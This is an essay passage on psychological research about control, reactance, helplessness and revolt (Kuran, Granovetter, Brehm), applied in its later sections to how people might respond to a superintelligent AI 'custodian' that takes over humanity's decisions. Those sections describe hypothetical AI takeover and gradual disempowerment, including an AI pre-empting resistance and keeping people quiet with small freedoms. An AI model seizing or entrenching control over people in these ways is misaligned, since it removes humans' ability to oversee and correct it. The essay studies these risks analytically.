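In their theory of group-based control, the psychologist Immo Fritsche and colleagues propose that people who feel powerless can regain a sense of control through their groups. Someone who doesn't feel able to affect the world alone may still feel that their group can.

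Stollberg, Fritsche and Bäcker (2015), in *Striving for group agency*, tested 93 students in Germany. Some described an important situation in their lives that they had not fully controlled, and the rest described one that they had fully controlled. After a short delay, the students named four groups they belonged to and rated from 1 to 4 how strongly they identified with each.

| Type of group | After recalling a lack of control | After recalling control |
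|---|---|---|
| Task group, such as a work team | 2.75 | 2.46 |
| Close group, such as a family | 3.74 | 3.83 |
| Social category, such as a nationality | 2.65 | 2.67 |
| Loose association, such as people at a bus stop | 1.81 | 1.66 |

Only the difference for task groups was significant (p = 0.02), at a little over 0.4 of a standard deviation. Stollberg and colleagues had predicted this because task groups exist to get things done. However, the students identified so strongly with their families that those scores had almost no room to rise. The study also had no neutral condition, so the difference may have arisen because remembering a time when they were in control made students feel less need for their teams.

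Two smaller experiments, with 47 and 78 participants, found that losing control made people more attracted to groups they thought could act together. A group's power or status made no such difference. So a powerless population might be drawn to a movement that is active and well organised but has no chance of winning.

People can also feel in control without having control. *The Control Motivation Function of Populist Attitudes* reports causal evidence that populist reasoning makes people feel more in control, which it can do without changing who governs. In earlier experiments that Stollberg and colleagues cite, people who felt powerless became more prejudiced, so they may direct their anger at a minority instead of the ruler. The long-term unemployed in Poland were more prejudiced than other people but less willing to protest.

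*To change, but not to preserve!* describes two experiments on people reminded of their lack of control. They tended to follow their group's norms if the group stood for social change, but not if it stood for keeping things as they were. In one experiment, this was true only of people who identified strongly with the group.

### Turning to governments and gods

Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed that people who lack control take comfort in believing that somebody else has it. In this theory of compensatory control, a government or a god can reassure people that events don't happen at random. If so, a ruler may gain people's support by taking away their control.

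In their best-known experiments, published as *God and the Government* (2008), Kay and colleagues reported that threatening people's sense of control strengthened their belief in God. According to *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, the effect appeared only when the researchers described God as controlling events, not as the creator. This fits the theory, since a creator who no longer intervenes offers little protection against chaos.

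But the effect on religious belief did not appear in a much larger test. In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. They registered their plan in advance, and Kay himself was on the team. People whose sense of control was threatened believed in a controlling God no more than people who were reminded that they had control. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* adds that Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives did believe more in a controlling God, though the Dutch did not. That correlation could have other explanations, for example that a religion may teach people that God decides what happens to them.

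The replication didn't test the claim about governments. The main evidence for that claim outside a laboratory is *God or country*, which reports that faith in God rises when faith in government falls, and vice versa. One of its studies surveyed Malaysian students two weeks before and two weeks after the 2008 general election, according to Scientific American's *In God We Trust*. But an election changes much more than people's sense of order, and after the failed replication it would be unwise to rely on this idea.

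The two theories also differ on whether people living under a dictator will look for a group that can act or trust the dictator more. The experiments can't show which would happen, because the participants mostly thought about private misfortunes that their government had not caused. Someone who finds the state reassuring after a car accident may not find it reassuring after the police have taken their house.

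### Peers who offer a choice

People who dislike being told what to do may still follow someone who seems free. Leander, vanDellen and colleagues (*Is Freedom Contagious?*, 2016) asked 160 American students under the legal drinking age to imagine a friend deciding whether to go to a party with alcohol. Some read that it had been a long time since the friend "had" the choice to go out and drink, which suggested that the friend valued being free to choose, while others read "made" instead of "had". All the students then rated advertisements for alcoholic and other drinks.

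Students high in trait reactance looked at the advertisements for longer if they had read the version about having a choice (p = 0.01). They also rated the advertisements somewhat more effective, though not significantly so (p = 0.08). In a second experiment, on marijuana, the researchers flashed words such as "rebel" too briefly for students to notice. Regular users who saw these words were slightly keener to join a friend who suggested marijuana as one option than a friend who would consider nothing else.

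Leander and colleagues warn that their samples were small and some effects marginal. Their participants also only imagined the friend. In *Peer effects on control-averse behavior*, people made actual choices and followed a peer who resisted control. But they also followed a generous peer when nobody was restricting them, and trait reactance did not predict who followed, so perhaps people just copy each other.

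If Leander and colleagues are right, how a movement recruits will matter. A colleague who tells Ruth that she could refuse to work on Friday might persuade her, whereas one who orders her to strike could sound like another manager. Peers may also affect what form resistance takes. Schumpe and Leander describe an experiment in which thrill-seekers became less willing to support political violence after learning of a peaceful but exciting way to pursue the same aims.

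### Hidden opposition

A population can look passive even when most people in it want the ruler gone. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argued that people often hide their opposition to a government because it is dangerous to be among the first to show it. He distinguished a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from their public preference, which they express openly.

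In Kuran's model, a person openly joins the opposition if

F(*S*) + N(*x*) > f(1 − *S*) + N(1 − *x*)

*S* is the share of the population that the person expects to side openly with the opposition, counting influential people such as soldiers more heavily. *x* is the person's private preference, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition. *F* is the social reward for siding with the opposition, and *f* is the social reward for siding with the government. Each reward grows with the size of that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when people say what they think.

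When *S* is close to zero, supporting the government brings large rewards and opposing it brings few, so even someone who hates the government (*x* = 1) may cheer at its parades. If *S* rises, the same person may start opposing the government even though their views haven't changed.

Kuran's formula leaves out the chance of victory because he assumes that people know their own support is too small to affect the outcome. They consider only what they personally stand to gain or lose. Under Wortman and Brehm's model, everyone in this population expects no control and should be helpless, yet the same people may soon overthrow the government.

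This would explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled Iran, the CIA described the country as stable and his position as secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would probably survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. Early in 1917, Lenin told Swiss listeners that people his age would die before the revolution came to Russia, and the Tsar fell within weeks. In a later article, *Now out of Never*, Kuran argued that East Europeans kept quiet about governments they despised, which made those governments look invincible, even to the East Europeans themselves, until 1989.

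The evidence that opposition was already widespread is weaker than the evidence that the revolution surprised people. Much of it comes from what people said afterward. Kuran himself points out that it was then prudent to exaggerate how early they had turned against the old regime, so these accounts may be no more sincere than the earlier cheering. Probably some people had hidden their views for years, while others changed their minds during the revolution and later forgot the change.

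### How one person can start a revolt

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had described a simpler version of the same process in 1978. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), a person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Suppose that two towns each have five residents, with these thresholds for joining a protest:

| | Ana | Boris | Clara | David | Eva | Number who protest |
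|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Second town | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Nobody protests in either town, because everyone is waiting for someone else to start. Then the police beat up Ana's brother, and she is so angry that her threshold falls to 0. In the first town, Ana goes out alone and Boris joins her. Clara joins when she sees two people, David when he sees three, and Eva when she sees four. All five are now protesting, although only Ana's attitude has changed.

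In the second town, Ana also goes out alone, but Boris needs to see two people out before he joins, so nobody joins her. The towns looked the same beforehand, and Boris's threshold differed by only one person, so a visitor could hardly have predicted which town would revolt. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes Granovetter's own example, in which the same small difference determines whether one person riots or 100 do.

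A rumour can bring people out even where Ana's protest could not. Suppose that Ana's brother is unharmed and her threshold is still 1, but people in the second town hear, falsely, that two people are already in the square. Ana, Boris and Clara all go there. Three people are now protesting, which is enough for David to join, and then Eva. Kuran thinks that changing beliefs about the size of the opposition is one of the main things revolutionary leaders do. Khomeini used strikes and demonstrations to convince people that nearly everyone opposed the Shah, and told his followers to appeal to the soldiers instead of attacking them. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a small group that uses violence to make the public think that opposition is widespread.

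Real people are less predictable than Boris and may protest on impulse. If each person has a 0.1% chance of protesting alone on a given day, a town of five will usually wait months for a first protester, while a city of 10,000 will have about ten every day. Macy and Evtushenko found in simulations that a little of this randomness could start a revolt in groups where nobody was willing to go first, and that it mattered more in larger groups.

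It also matters how many other people each person can see. In computer simulations by Makowsky and Rubin (2011), centralised authority reduced change when people were connected only to those nearby, but increased it when their networks reached further.

These are models, and Granovetter did not test his on real crowds. Nobody can observe a person's threshold before they act on it, so it is easy to invent thresholds that fit any revolt, or the absence of one. Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* recounts how Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian vegetable seller, set himself on fire in 2010 after the police humiliated him, triggering protests across the Arab world. The model helps explain how one man's act could matter so much, but it could not have predicted that this act would, when so many others had gone unnoticed.

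### Do revolts follow rising expectations?

Alexis de Tocqueville, writing about the French Revolution, observed that people may put up with oppression for a long time and then rebel when the government relaxes it. The revolution drew much of its strength from districts near Paris where peasants had long been freer and wealthier than elsewhere. The Iranian Revolution also fits this pattern, because the Shah had allowed more press freedom and open trials for some civilians shortly before the protests grew.

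Wortman and Brehm's model offers one reason why protest can follow reform. People who have never had a say, like Omar at the warehouse, have no freedom to lose. A reform may teach them to expect some control, and the next refusal then arouses reactance. But Kuran explains the same events without assuming that people have come to expect more control. Protest is safer when a government punishes fewer people, and a freer press lets critics discover how many others agree with them.

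History also provides plenty of evidence against the idea that revolts follow a period of rising hopes. Petrograd in February 1917, for example, doesn't look like a city whose hopes had been rising. Russia was at war, and rumours of food shortages had people queuing in the streets. A factory had just locked out 20,000 workers, and women were marching for Women's Day. The Tsar's usual regiments were at the front, and their inexperienced replacements lost discipline when they met the crowds.

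Kuran also cites a 1972 study by Snyder and Tilly, which found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. This counts against any theory that frustration alone can cause revolt, including frustration at disappointed hopes. Anyone who looks for reforms only in the years before revolutions will also miss the reforms that led to no revolution, such as Spain's after Franco died in 1975.

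Prisons allow a closer comparison, since prisoners live under one authority and sometimes riot. In *Forging Social Order and Its Breakdown*, Useem and Goldstone compared two reforms of the 1990s. New Mexico privatized several prisons, and riots soon followed. New York kept Rikers Island under public management and introduced reforms that ended many years of riots and violence, which is evidence against the idea that improvement is dangerous in itself. Useem and Goldstone think the difference lay in how administrators and governments ran the prisons, and that existing theories of riots could not explain both cases.

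Two cases can't show which part of a reform made the difference. *Collective Violence In Prisons* (1999) points out that nearly all research on riots depends on official reports, newspapers and inquiries held afterwards. None of these can show what prisoners expected the week before a riot, which a test of rising expectations would need.

### What restarts resistance

The histories suggest that a quiet population starts to resist when people see that the ruler can be beaten and are confident that others will join them. Either condition can exist without the other. Everyone may know that their neighbours hate the government but stay at home because the army will shoot. Or a government may have just lost a war while each citizen wrongly believes that everyone else is loyal.

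Soldiers matter so much because their refusal to fire shows both that the government has lost its main weapon and that some of the people it trusted most have changed sides. Kuran cites the economist Gordon Tullock's 1987 observation that even very inefficient regimes, such as those in Albania and North Korea, tended to survive while their elites stayed united.

In the earlier illustration, one successful request was enough to start Ruth asking for swaps again. In a population, thousands of people can see the same success, so they may all start trying again at about the same time. A failure that thousands of people see may also discourage them all at once. If the police arrest the second town's Ana within minutes, Boris may want to see three people protesting before he joins in next time.

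Seeing that a ruler is weak might also change what people want. Kuran treated private preferences as fixed while a revolt spreads, but drivers in Laurin's study viewed a law more favorably once they thought it was certain to take effect. If people respond the same way to a ruler who looks permanent, some of their opposition will disappear, and it may return when the ruler starts to look beatable. A secret ballot taken before the ruler looked weak would then underestimate how many people might revolt.

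### Helpless or merely compliant?

A compliant population obeys because resistance is dangerous or seems pointless for now, and would resist if that changed. A helpless one would be slow to resist even then. Both look quiet from the outside, as does a population that has come to approve of its ruler.

| | Compliant | Helpless | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a secret ballot | Votes against the ruler | Votes against the ruler, or doesn't bother to vote | Votes for the ruler |
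| In parts of life that the ruler leaves alone | Active | Often passive | Active |
| When protest becomes safe and others are protesting | Joins quickly | Joins late, after several successes, or not at all | Stays at home |

The last row is the best test, but usually nobody can carry it out until a revolt has begun. The second row is easier to observe. If people across a country run small businesses, help their neighbours and joke about the president at home, the population is probably not helpless, even if it is obedient at parades. A secret ballot would reveal little if voters suspected that the ruler was reading their ballot papers.

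Most populations will contain all three kinds of people, and a few helpless people can stop a protest from growing if others are waiting for them to join. Suppose the first town's Boris is helpless, and no number of protesters would bring him out. When Ana protests, Clara is still waiting for a second person, and David and Eva are waiting for Clara. Ana therefore protests alone, although three of the other four residents would join a large enough protest.

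## Which response would people show under a superintelligent custodian?

A superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Suppose one becomes humanity's custodian. It keeps everyone fed, housed, healthy and safe, and makes every important decision, including what the economy produces, what the laws are and whether people ever get control back. Nobody has lived under anything like this, so predictions have to rest on evidence from students given puzzles and from people in dormitories, prisons and dictatorships, where those in charge were never much smarter than the people they controlled.

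The predictions also assume that the custodian leaves people's minds alone. If it drugged them, or could talk anyone into anything, their response would depend on what it wanted, and research on ordinary people would do little to predict it.

### What the response depends on

Most people expect to choose where they live and how they bring up their children, but have never expected to influence a war or an interest rate. A custodian that set everyone's bedtime might therefore arouse more reactance than one that replaced every government but let people choose their own bedtimes. Humanity's control over its own future may be the largest loss of all, but hardly anyone thinks they personally can exercise it.

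*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% of 1,000 registered American voters surveyed thought humans would keep little or no control over a superintelligent AI. Such low expectations should weaken reactance. But a voter can expect humanity to lose control without having imagined losing a particular freedom of her own, such as moving house without an AI's permission.

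The more a loss matters to people, the harder they should be willing to work to reverse it. How much it matters again depends on what they think they have lost. For example, someone whose mother has just been cured in an AI-run hospital may not care who appointed its director.

People also have to notice the loss before they can get angry about it, as Laurin's experiments on attention suggest. A custodian would have plenty of good news to distract them, and if the loss were spread over 20 years, no single moment would stand out as a reason for anger.

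Few human laws are absolute restrictions, but a custodian's rule could be one, which should favour rationalization. People would also have to see its rule as permanent. Someone who suspects that the AI has a hidden weakness, or that its makers kept an off switch, has a reason to keep fighting even if she is wrong.

It may also matter whether people see an agent behind the restriction. People can react against machines. Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann found in 2004 that when experts or software gave people unsolicited advice against an option they liked, people tended to do the opposite. In 2011, Maaike Roubroeks, Jaap Ham and Cees Midden gave people advice on saving energy with a washing machine, either as plain text or with a picture or film of a robot. People reported more reactance when the adviser seemed more like a social being. A custodian with a name and a face might therefore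 meet more resistance than one that people experience as an impersonal system, though advice about laundry is very different from custody.

People may blame someone other than the custodian. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Some 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If those leaders lost control along with everyone else, many people might direct their anger at leaders who could no longer restore the freedom people had lost.

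Finally, the choices that remain may affect whether people stay active, as they seemed to for the English prisoners serving life sentences.

Four versions of custody differ on most of these conditions:

| | Sudden open takeover | Gradual loss of influence | Custody with local choices | Born into custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people expect control? | Yes | Yes, but less each year | Yes, and they keep some | Hardly |
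| Do they notice the loss? | At once | Late, or in pieces | When the custodian refuses something | Only if they learn how others lived |
| Does it look reversible? | Perhaps at first | Yes, while it still is | Only in small matters | No |
| Whom do they blame? | The AI or its makers | Companies, politicians or nobody | The AI, for particular refusals | Probably nobody |

The versions can overlap. A sudden takeover could leave people many local choices, and any custody that lasts long enough will include people who were born into it.

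### High stakes and an unbeatable opponent

People under a custodian would have lost more freedom than anyone in the research, which makes fierce resistance more likely. But they couldn't defeat the custodian, so their resistance would also tend to be short. A rough calculation suggests how these two influences combine.

Suppose that Ruth, from the warehouse, is 90% sure at first that resistance can work. If it can, each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If it can't, every attempt fails. Let *V* be the value of success, measured in units of what one attempt costs her. If she thinks only one attempt ahead, she will try again after *n* failures as long as

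*q* × P(resistance can work | *n* failures) × *V* ≥ 1

| Value of success (*V*) | Attempts before she stops, if *q* = 20% | Attempts before she stops, if *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 24 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 438 |
| 1,000,000 | 65 | 1,136 |

Once she has started, the stakes have surprisingly little effect on how many attempts she makes. In the middle column, raising the value of success from 1,000 to 1,000,000 less than doubles the number of attempts. Each failure lowers her confidence by a constant factor, so a tenfold increase in the stakes adds only about ten attempts.

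Ruth's beliefs about what a failure proves matter much more. If she expected a long struggle in which any single attempt would probably fail, she would learn little from a hundred failures. A superintelligence could make failures very informative, for example by announcing each plot before the plotters had met. And since Ruth can learn from other people's failures, millions of people could give up without trying after seeing 34 defeats on television.

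People sometimes resist for reasons other than winning, which the calculation leaves out. The sociologist Rachel Einwohner argued in 2003 that the Jewish fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto rose up in 1943 after concluding that the Germans would kill them whatever they did. They had no real hope of victory and fought for an honourable death. The 1975 model would have predicted that their hopelessness would make them passive.

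But those fighters had nothing left to lose by resisting. A custodian that keeps people safe and comfortable gives each of them a lot to lose, even if it never threatens anybody. Its generosity might shorten the resistance as much as its power does.

### A sudden, open takeover

People would probably respond to a sudden takeover with widespread anger and some early resistance, and then most would obey. The research doesn't show whether the anger and resistance would last days or years.

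The evidence for anger is stronger than the evidence for resistance. In puzzle experiments, performance rose after one or two failures in only about half of the papers. Newly unemployed people in Poland showed no extra drive, and English prisoners at the start of life sentences were angry but mostly passive. So there could be much more anger than resistance in the first weeks, especially if people were frightened or didn't know what they could usefully attack.

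People who obeyed later would not necessarily be helpless, since they might put their effort into something else, as most long-term prisoners do. Many people would probably hide their opposition, as Kuran thought people do under dictators, and would join a revolt if the custodian looked weak.

A superintelligent custodian would give people fewer openings to revolt than the Shah did. Revolutions often depend on soldiers refusing to fire, and an AI with its own machines wouldn't need soldiers. The nearest equivalent to such a refusal might be a conflict between the custodian and another AI system, which would show people that the custodian was vulnerable and had an enemy they could join.

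People might hardly resist if living standards rose at once and the custodian convinced everyone that its rule was final. But Laurin and colleagues doubt that people rationalize restrictions that are too sudden or abhorrent, and many people would find this one abhorrent. According to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 80% of Americans would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI was their direct supervisor. Respondents presumably assumed that they could find another job, so the poll is much better evidence of what they would choose than of whether they would fight an AI's rule.

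The prediction could also fail in the other direction if the custodian provided badly. People would then have less to lose, and each shortage would remind them that the custodian was in charge.

### A gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control without a takeover, or even without a single custodian. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to run them. As AI replaces people, this reason disappears:

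1. Companies that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, so less money goes to workers.
2. Governments come to live on taxes on AI profits, and have less reason to care what citizens want.
3. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more people.
4. People still vote, strike and choose what to buy, but all of this has less effect.

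In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps through a basic income, but lose their say over an economy that seems to be thriving. This is close to custody, because people are still provided for. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

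This process fits reactance theory poorly because people can lose control while keeping their freedoms. Suppose 100 workers make everything a factory sells, so a walkout would stop all sales. Twenty years later, AI does 95% of the work, and a walkout by the remaining workers costs the owner only 5% of sales. The workers are still as free to strike as before, so there is no obvious threat to react against.

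People would probably get irritated at particular changes but rely on the custodian a good deal and resign themselves to its control, with no clear moment of revolt. Something similar has happened with personal data. In 2019, the communication researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow described "digital resignation", in which people want to control what companies learn about them but think they can't. In an American survey that Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper published in 2015, 84% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, 65% had come to accept that they had little, and 58% agreed with both statements.

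Draper and Turow argue that companies cultivate this feeling, for instance with privacy policies that are hard to understand. Better information may not remove it, since in the 2015 survey, people who knew more about how marketers use personal data were more likely to give up their own data for a discount.

Resigned people still want the control they lost, so they have not rationalized the loss. They also aren't helpless in general, since someone who clicks "accept" on every website may also run a business. Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini, who studied German internet users in 2020, treated resignation as separate from feeling powerless. The distinction is useful because a person can feel powerless about her data and still take precautions. None of this research followed people from the day they first lost control, so it can't show whether they resisted before they gave up.

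Relying on AI might also make people passive. Cui and Khan (2026), in *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education*, surveyed 457 Chinese students. Those who depended more on AI scored higher on learned helplessness (a correlation of 0.58), and the more helpless students enjoyed learning less (−0.51). Cui and Khan suggest that success can cause helplessness. A student who keeps getting good marks for work an AI did may conclude that her own thinking makes no difference.

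This recalls Maier and Seligman's pigeons, which learned more slowly after getting free food. But although the student has lost confidence in her own ability, she still controls her marks in the sense that matters to the original theory, because she will fail if she neither uses the AI nor writes the essay herself. Under a custodian, she would get food whatever she did, which is much closer to the pigeons' situation.

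The survey is also weak evidence that AI causes helplessness. Cui and Khan questioned each student only once, so they can't rule out that students who already felt hopeless about their work turned to AI. The questionnaires on dependency and helplessness also overlap. One item on dependency asked whether other people had told the student she couldn't work or think without AI, which is close to asking whether she felt helpless. The link between dependency and helplessness was somewhat weaker among students who understood AI better (p = 0.03).

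People can notice even gradual change. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, people complained that companies had forced AI on them. One woman had switched her search engine and email to avoid it, which is how Brehm would expect someone to restore a freedom. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) describes students booing a graduation speaker who called AI the next industrial revolution. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios tend to assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A large enough backlash could interrupt that progress.

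People have the most leverage early on, when they have the least reason to be angry. By the time the loss of control is obvious, a strike may have little effect, and there may be no other search engine to switch to. People might lose the means of regaining control before they want to use them, so Wortman and Brehm's sequence of reactance followed by helplessness would never begin.

### Opposing AI while expecting it

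People can oppose superintelligence and also think nobody will stop it. Most polls cover only one of these views. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, covered both. On AI that far exceeds human abilities, 64% thought developers should never build it, or should do so only after confirming that it was safe and controllable. But 67% expected developers to build it, and only 23% expected something to prevent them. Since these first two figures add up to 131%, at least 31% of respondents must have given both answers. Some of them may have expected developers to make it safe first, rather than being resigned to an outcome they opposed.

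People who knew more about what AI can already do were again more pessimistic. Among those who knew most, 77% expected superhuman AI, and 77% thought the danger of losing control of it was a good reason not to build it. Among those who knew least, the figures were 54% and 52%.

More recent polls also find that people want AI to be controlled but have little trust in the government or political parties to control it. Mousicos reports that 58% of voters oppose companies building superintelligence. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. But in the same poll, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial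 Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 36% of voters trust the federal government to regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023.

This looks like digital resignation rather than helplessness. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that more than two thirds of American voters supported a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until there were safeguards and to ban superintelligence. Helpless people would have little reason to care about a bill. But the theories are about how much effort people make, and answering a pollster takes almost none, so the poll is limited evidence.

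How many people seem ready to resist also depends on how pollsters ask. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. When the institute varied the wording of a question about oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. When a Quinnipiac University poll offered a range of options, 30% of people wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it.

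Trust in AI can also follow party lines. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. If trust depends so much on politics, a custodian that seemed to favour one side might face serious resistance from only half the population.

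### Custody that leaves local choices

A custodian might keep the final say over weapons, energy, AI research and the law, and leave people to run their homes, clubs and towns. Most people would probably stay active and many would be content, with occasional fights over what the custodian refused to allow.

Nursing homes are a useful comparison because the staff mean well and the residents have done nothing wrong. In 1976, the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents on two floors of a home in Connecticut. On one floor, they reminded residents how much they could decide for themselves and let them choose a plant to look after and an evening to watch a film. Residents on the other floor heard how well the staff would care for them, got a plant that the nurses watered, and had their film night chosen by the staff.

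Three weeks later, nurses thought that most residents on the first floor had improved and most on the second had got worse. After 18 months, 15% of the first group had died, compared with 30% of the second. In groups this small, the difference in deaths could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.09), and any other difference between the floors could have contributed. Still, the research suggests that very small choices can keep people active in an institution that decides almost everything else.

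Taking such choices away may be worse than never offering them. Richard Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported in 1978 that residents of another home who could choose when students visited them did better than others at first. After the visits ended, they declined more than residents who had never had that choice. The American prisoners who wanted more choice about group therapy were also defending a small freedom. A custodian that kept changing what people could decide might therefore face more trouble than a stricter but more consistent one.

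This prediction depends on the choices having real effects. If a town elects a council and the custodian overrules it every time, residents will learn from years of experience that voting is useless, which people with no council would only have assumed.

Letting people make local choices could also prolong resistance. People who run a town expect to control things, know each other, and are used to acting together, so they can organise a revolt more easily. But a custodian that wanted a quiet population could conclude from the same evidence that small freedoms keep people busy, so allowing them would not prove that it was kind.

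### People born into custody

According to Brehm's theory, children born under a custodian should feel no more reactance at not choosing their government than Omar felt at not choosing his shifts. They might accept the custodian as they accept the weather. The record experiment gives this prediction some support, because students who had expected no choice showed no reactance.

However, every child grows up controlling something. In 1990, Michael Lewis, Steven Alessandri and Margaret Sullivan taught babies between two and eight months old to pull a string that turned on music and a picture. When the string stopped working, the babies pulled more and looked angry. So people come to expect control within minutes, long before anyone teaches them about freedom. A child who decides what to build and whom to play with could later ask why the custodian decides everything else.

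Children can also learn what they are missing. Frederick Douglass, who was born into slavery in Maryland and later escaped, wrote that learning to read made him see his condition clearly but gave him no remedy for it, and that he at times envied other slaves for their ignorance. But Douglass lived alongside free people and knew there were states without slavery. Under a worldwide custodian, nobody would be free, and children could learn about self-government only from histories and old people. Whether they learned what they were missing would depend largely on whether the custodian let them.

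If people want control in general, as Greenaway's experiments with random noises hint, those born into custody might feel restless even if they didn't miss any particular freedom. They might not know what was wrong, which would make it hard to organise a movement to change it.

Dependence seems more likely than helplessness in this group. They would have no history of failed attempts, and the revised theory of helplessness gives no reason to expect comfortable people to become passive. They could be cheerful and busy but unable to run a power station or settle a dispute if the custodian stopped working.

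A population could therefore stop resisting over a century even if no individual changed, because those who remembered self-rule would die and be replaced by people who had never expected to rule themselves.

### Could it be a good life?

Suppose most people under a custodian are content. Philosophers disagree about whether this would mean things have gone well.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers a world in which technology has solved every practical problem. People there would have no useful work, and even shopping, exercise and raising children might lose their practical point, because machines could get the same results or better. Bostrom thinks life could still be extremely good. People could have far more pleasure than now, and richer experiences of things such as beauty. They could do things for their own sake, set themselves artificial goals as players do in games, and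 keep up traditions and relationships that require them to take part in person.

This is a good answer to the worry that people need to be useful, but a poor one to the worry that they need to rule themselves, because a person could have all of these things and still be unable to refuse the custodian anything. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is not free, even if the master never interferes, because the slave depends on the master's goodwill. On this view, even a benevolent custodian wrongs people, or at least leaves them worse off.

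Their contentment might also be poor evidence that the arrangement is good. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses people who stop wanting something because they can't have it, like the fox in the fable who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster doubts that satisfying the wants they have left makes a situation good or just. If people approve of a custodian because they are stuck with it, they might have approved of a much worse one.

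A defender of custody could reply that people hand over important decisions all the time. A patient lets a surgeon decide where to cut, and hardly any citizen has ever changed a law. If the custodian ended war and most disease, many people would be alive only because of it, and it seems harsh to tell them they would be better off governing themselves badly. The usual answer is that patients can change surgeons and voters can together remove a government. Kulveit and colleagues add that even terrible regimes have depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs, but a custodian might not depend on people in this way.

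Much of this disagreement is about why self-rule matters. If it matters mainly as protection against bad rulers, a reliably good custodian would make it unnecessary. But people would have to be sure the custodian was good before giving up self-rule, because they couldn't correct a mistake later. If self-rule is valuable in itself, even a perfect custodian would take something from people that it couldn't give back.

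People's contentment would be more informative if they could leave, or switch the custodian off, and chose not to. They would need to know what the alternative was like and believe that they really had the choice. But a custodian that people could dismiss would no longer have the final say, so this evidence can come only from a milder arrangement than complete custody.
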